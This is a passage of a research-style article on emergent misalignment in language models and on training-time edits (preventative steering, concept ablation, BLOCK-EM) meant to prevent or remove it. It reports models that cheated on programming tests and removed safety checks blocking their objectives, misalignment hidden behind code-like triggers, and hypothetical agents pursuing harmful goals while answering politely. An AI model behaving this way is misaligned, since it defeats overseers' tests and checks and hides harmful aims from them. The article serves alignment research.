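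More training is the ordinary way to change weights. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. Just 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment to 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with good health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the apparent speed of such repairs to differences in response length between the datasets. When that study's researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

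### Why an edit during training can change the weights

An edit during training changes what the weights have to learn. Suppose a model gives the answers in its training data most easily when its hidden state contains 5 units of a harmful trait's direction. The weights supply s units and the researchers' edit adds α, so the training error is

(s + α − 5)².

Training changes s until the error is zero, which happens at s = 5 − α. After training, the researchers lift the edit and only s remains. In this invented example, the possible edits have very different results:

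| Edit during training | Units of the trait supplied by the weights afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Add 5 units | 0 |
| Subtract 5 units | 10 |
| Project the direction out | 0, but the training error stays at 25 |

Adding the harmful trait to the hidden states during fine-tuning keeps the weights from learning it, because the edit already supplies the trait. Subtracting the trait makes the weights learn more of it to compensate. Projection makes s irrelevant to the error, so training doesn't push the weights to change along that direction. But the error remains, so training still pushes the weights toward another way of producing the same answers.

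Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these edits, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors*. They find a vector for a trait such as sycophancy by comparing the model's hidden states under system prompts that evoke the trait with those under prompts that discourage it. They add the vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning and leave it out at deployment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation as the calculation above, that the model no longer needs to shift along the vector's direction to fit the data.

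Chen and colleagues favoured this method because it preserved the model's general abilities well. They also found that steering at a single layer doesn't always stop a model from acquiring the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues did not test whether the method makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This matters because the vector exposes the model to a harmful trait throughout training, and steering models while they run is known to weaken safety in unintended ways.

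There is also evidence that subtracting a trait can backfire. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to compensation, as in the example, but they trained only one model under each condition.

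### Blocking the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), projects unwanted directions out of the hidden states while the model trains. The researchers find these directions by comparing the original model with a copy that has already become misaligned, so a developer using the method this way must first train a misaligned copy. According to Nadaf, the method reduced misalignment by about a factor of ten.

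Nadaf's subspace avoids that requirement because it comes from the original model. Projecting it out throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. As in earlier experiments, the random subspace is a weak control. Still, the edited model's answers were fluent, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop.

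The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, partly because Nadaf measured success by how misaligned the advice was. It remains unclear whether the edit blocked a specific route to misalignment or made the model unable to play any bad character.

The same projection had almost no effect when Nadaf applied it to the weight updates instead of the hidden states. Misalignment was 26.6 percent with this restriction and 26.7 percent without it. Fine-tuning could apparently still produce the persona through weight changes in other directions. So a researcher who knows a harmful direction in the hidden states doesn't necessarily know which weight changes to forbid.

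Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept more of the narrow task by penalising the trait instead of deleting it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned version and chose 20 features at layer 20 that passed two tests. Strengthening the feature in the original model had to cause misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned model had to reduce misalignment. (For features that fine-tuning had suppressed, the signs were reversed.) They then trained the original model with the objective

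total loss = task loss + λ · E[Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ′)²].

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ′ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when training pushes a feature above its original level or, for the suppressed features, below it.

Without the penalty, a model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent, and a much stronger one to 2.8 percent, although 12 percent of answers were then incoherent. Penalising these features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of training data. Across six domains, one setting reduced it by 93 percent on average, while incoherent answers increased by 2.7 points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent. Penalising random features had little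 or no effect.

The penalty applies only during training, so these results come from models that run without an edit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than either preventative steering or steering the finished model, for the same performance on the narrow task.

The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the narrow task was itself to give bad advice. Most developers would want a model to learn something harmless without also picking up a harmful trait, so for them it would not be a drawback if a method also suppressed bad advice.

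### How the trait comes back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations. The 20 features might have changed meaning, the model might have used other directions at the same layer, or layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce the behaviour without those features.

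To test the last explanation, they froze all the later layers. Misalignment still returned, so its return didn't depend on changes to those layers. In a model where misalignment had returned, they then replaced the layer-20 states with the original model's at each generated token. This eliminated the misalignment, which shows that the harmful signal was already present at layer 20. The autoencoder still reconstructed the states well, which makes it less likely that the features had changed meaning.

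A new search at layer 20 then found further features that could steer the model towards misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the old and new features together, misalignment stayed lower during long training. The best explanation is that training came to use other directions for the same trait. In BERT, too, removing one set of directions left part-of-speech information in others, but that information was there before the removal. Here, the penalty blocked the easiest way of fitting the data, so training favoured developing another.

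Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they penalised a trait's direction during training, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass when the persona subspace was projected out completely. This may mean that complete projection prevents misalignment more durably than a penalty does. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it may have had no workable way to learn either the advice or the misalignment.

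The trait can also persist in a form that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the coding data. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3 percent for a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard test but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

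Dubiński and colleagues did not edit hidden states, but one of the methods they tested, inoculation prompting, is closely parallel to preventative steering. It adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour or presents it as acceptable. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to adopt the trait in general, much as the textbook explains preventative steering. The model may then learn to show the trait only when something triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction later brought out the misalignment, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

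Preventative steering might leave a trigger of the same kind. During training, the model learns to give bad answers while the harmful vector is present in its hidden states. Those answers might return if a later prompt evokes the same vector, for instance by asking the model to play a villain. This is an inference from how the method works, and researchers could test it by comparing models trained with and without the vector, first on neutral questions and then on prompts that evoke the trait.

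An edit at run time has to stay on in every conversation, but researchers can adjust it when they discover a new trigger. An edit during training protects every copy of the finished model without further edits, but researchers have to anticipate the trait, and only someone who controls the training can apply the edit. The edit is also no longer active if a user later fine-tunes the model on bad data, so the model can still learn the trait.

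### From a persona to a long-term goal

These experiments give some reason to think that edits could work on long-term goals. The persona lasts without any reminder in the prompt, affects many subjects, and need not correspond to a single planned word. But removing a direction suppressed most of it in some models, and edits during training kept other models from acquiring it. If a model represented a harmful goal just as consistently, the same methods might find and weaken it.

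Wang and colleagues also studied behaviour closer to goal pursuit. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they were more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective. Steering GPT-4o with a feature for descriptions of crimes increased this behaviour. The experiment shows how to cause actions against oversight by steering along a direction in the hidden states, but not how to prevent them.

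The first argument against the inference is that emergent misalignment tends to be worse on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues tested models on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt's hidden state lay from the training data in the original model. The average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the misaligned model's answer was −0.73. A model pursuing a goal should act on it whenever it has the opportunity, even in situations unlike its training examples, so this pattern looks more like a habit applied too broadly.

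Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced almost the same correlation as the harmful training. The difference between instruction and training is therefore less clear than the average suggests. A persona could also become stronger in familiar contexts.

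A more serious problem is that a model can have a harmful goal without a harmful persona. An agent could pursue an unwanted outcome while answering politely, giving sound advice and refusing to discuss crimes. Removing a direction for an openly villainous persona would leave such an agent unchanged. Even if the model originally acquired its goal along with that persona, it might still know how to reach the outcome after the persona is removed, and pursue that outcome again for another reason.

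Finding the right direction would also be harder for a hidden goal, which might produce no bad answers to compare with good ones until a rare opportunity arises. Soligo and colleagues could compare aligned answers with misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues note that their audit was relatively easy because they already had prompts that reliably brought out the behaviour, and because the fine-tuning was short and changed the model conspicuously. Nadaf needed no misaligned model, but still had to describe the trait in advance.

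A direct test would start with a villainous agent trained to pursue an unwanted outcome through several kinds of multi-step task. Researchers would remove its persona direction, block its usual method, and see whether it still worked towards that outcome. They would repeat the test on a second agent that pursued the same outcome in a friendly manner. If the edit stopped only the villainous agent, it would have removed a character trait rather than the goal.
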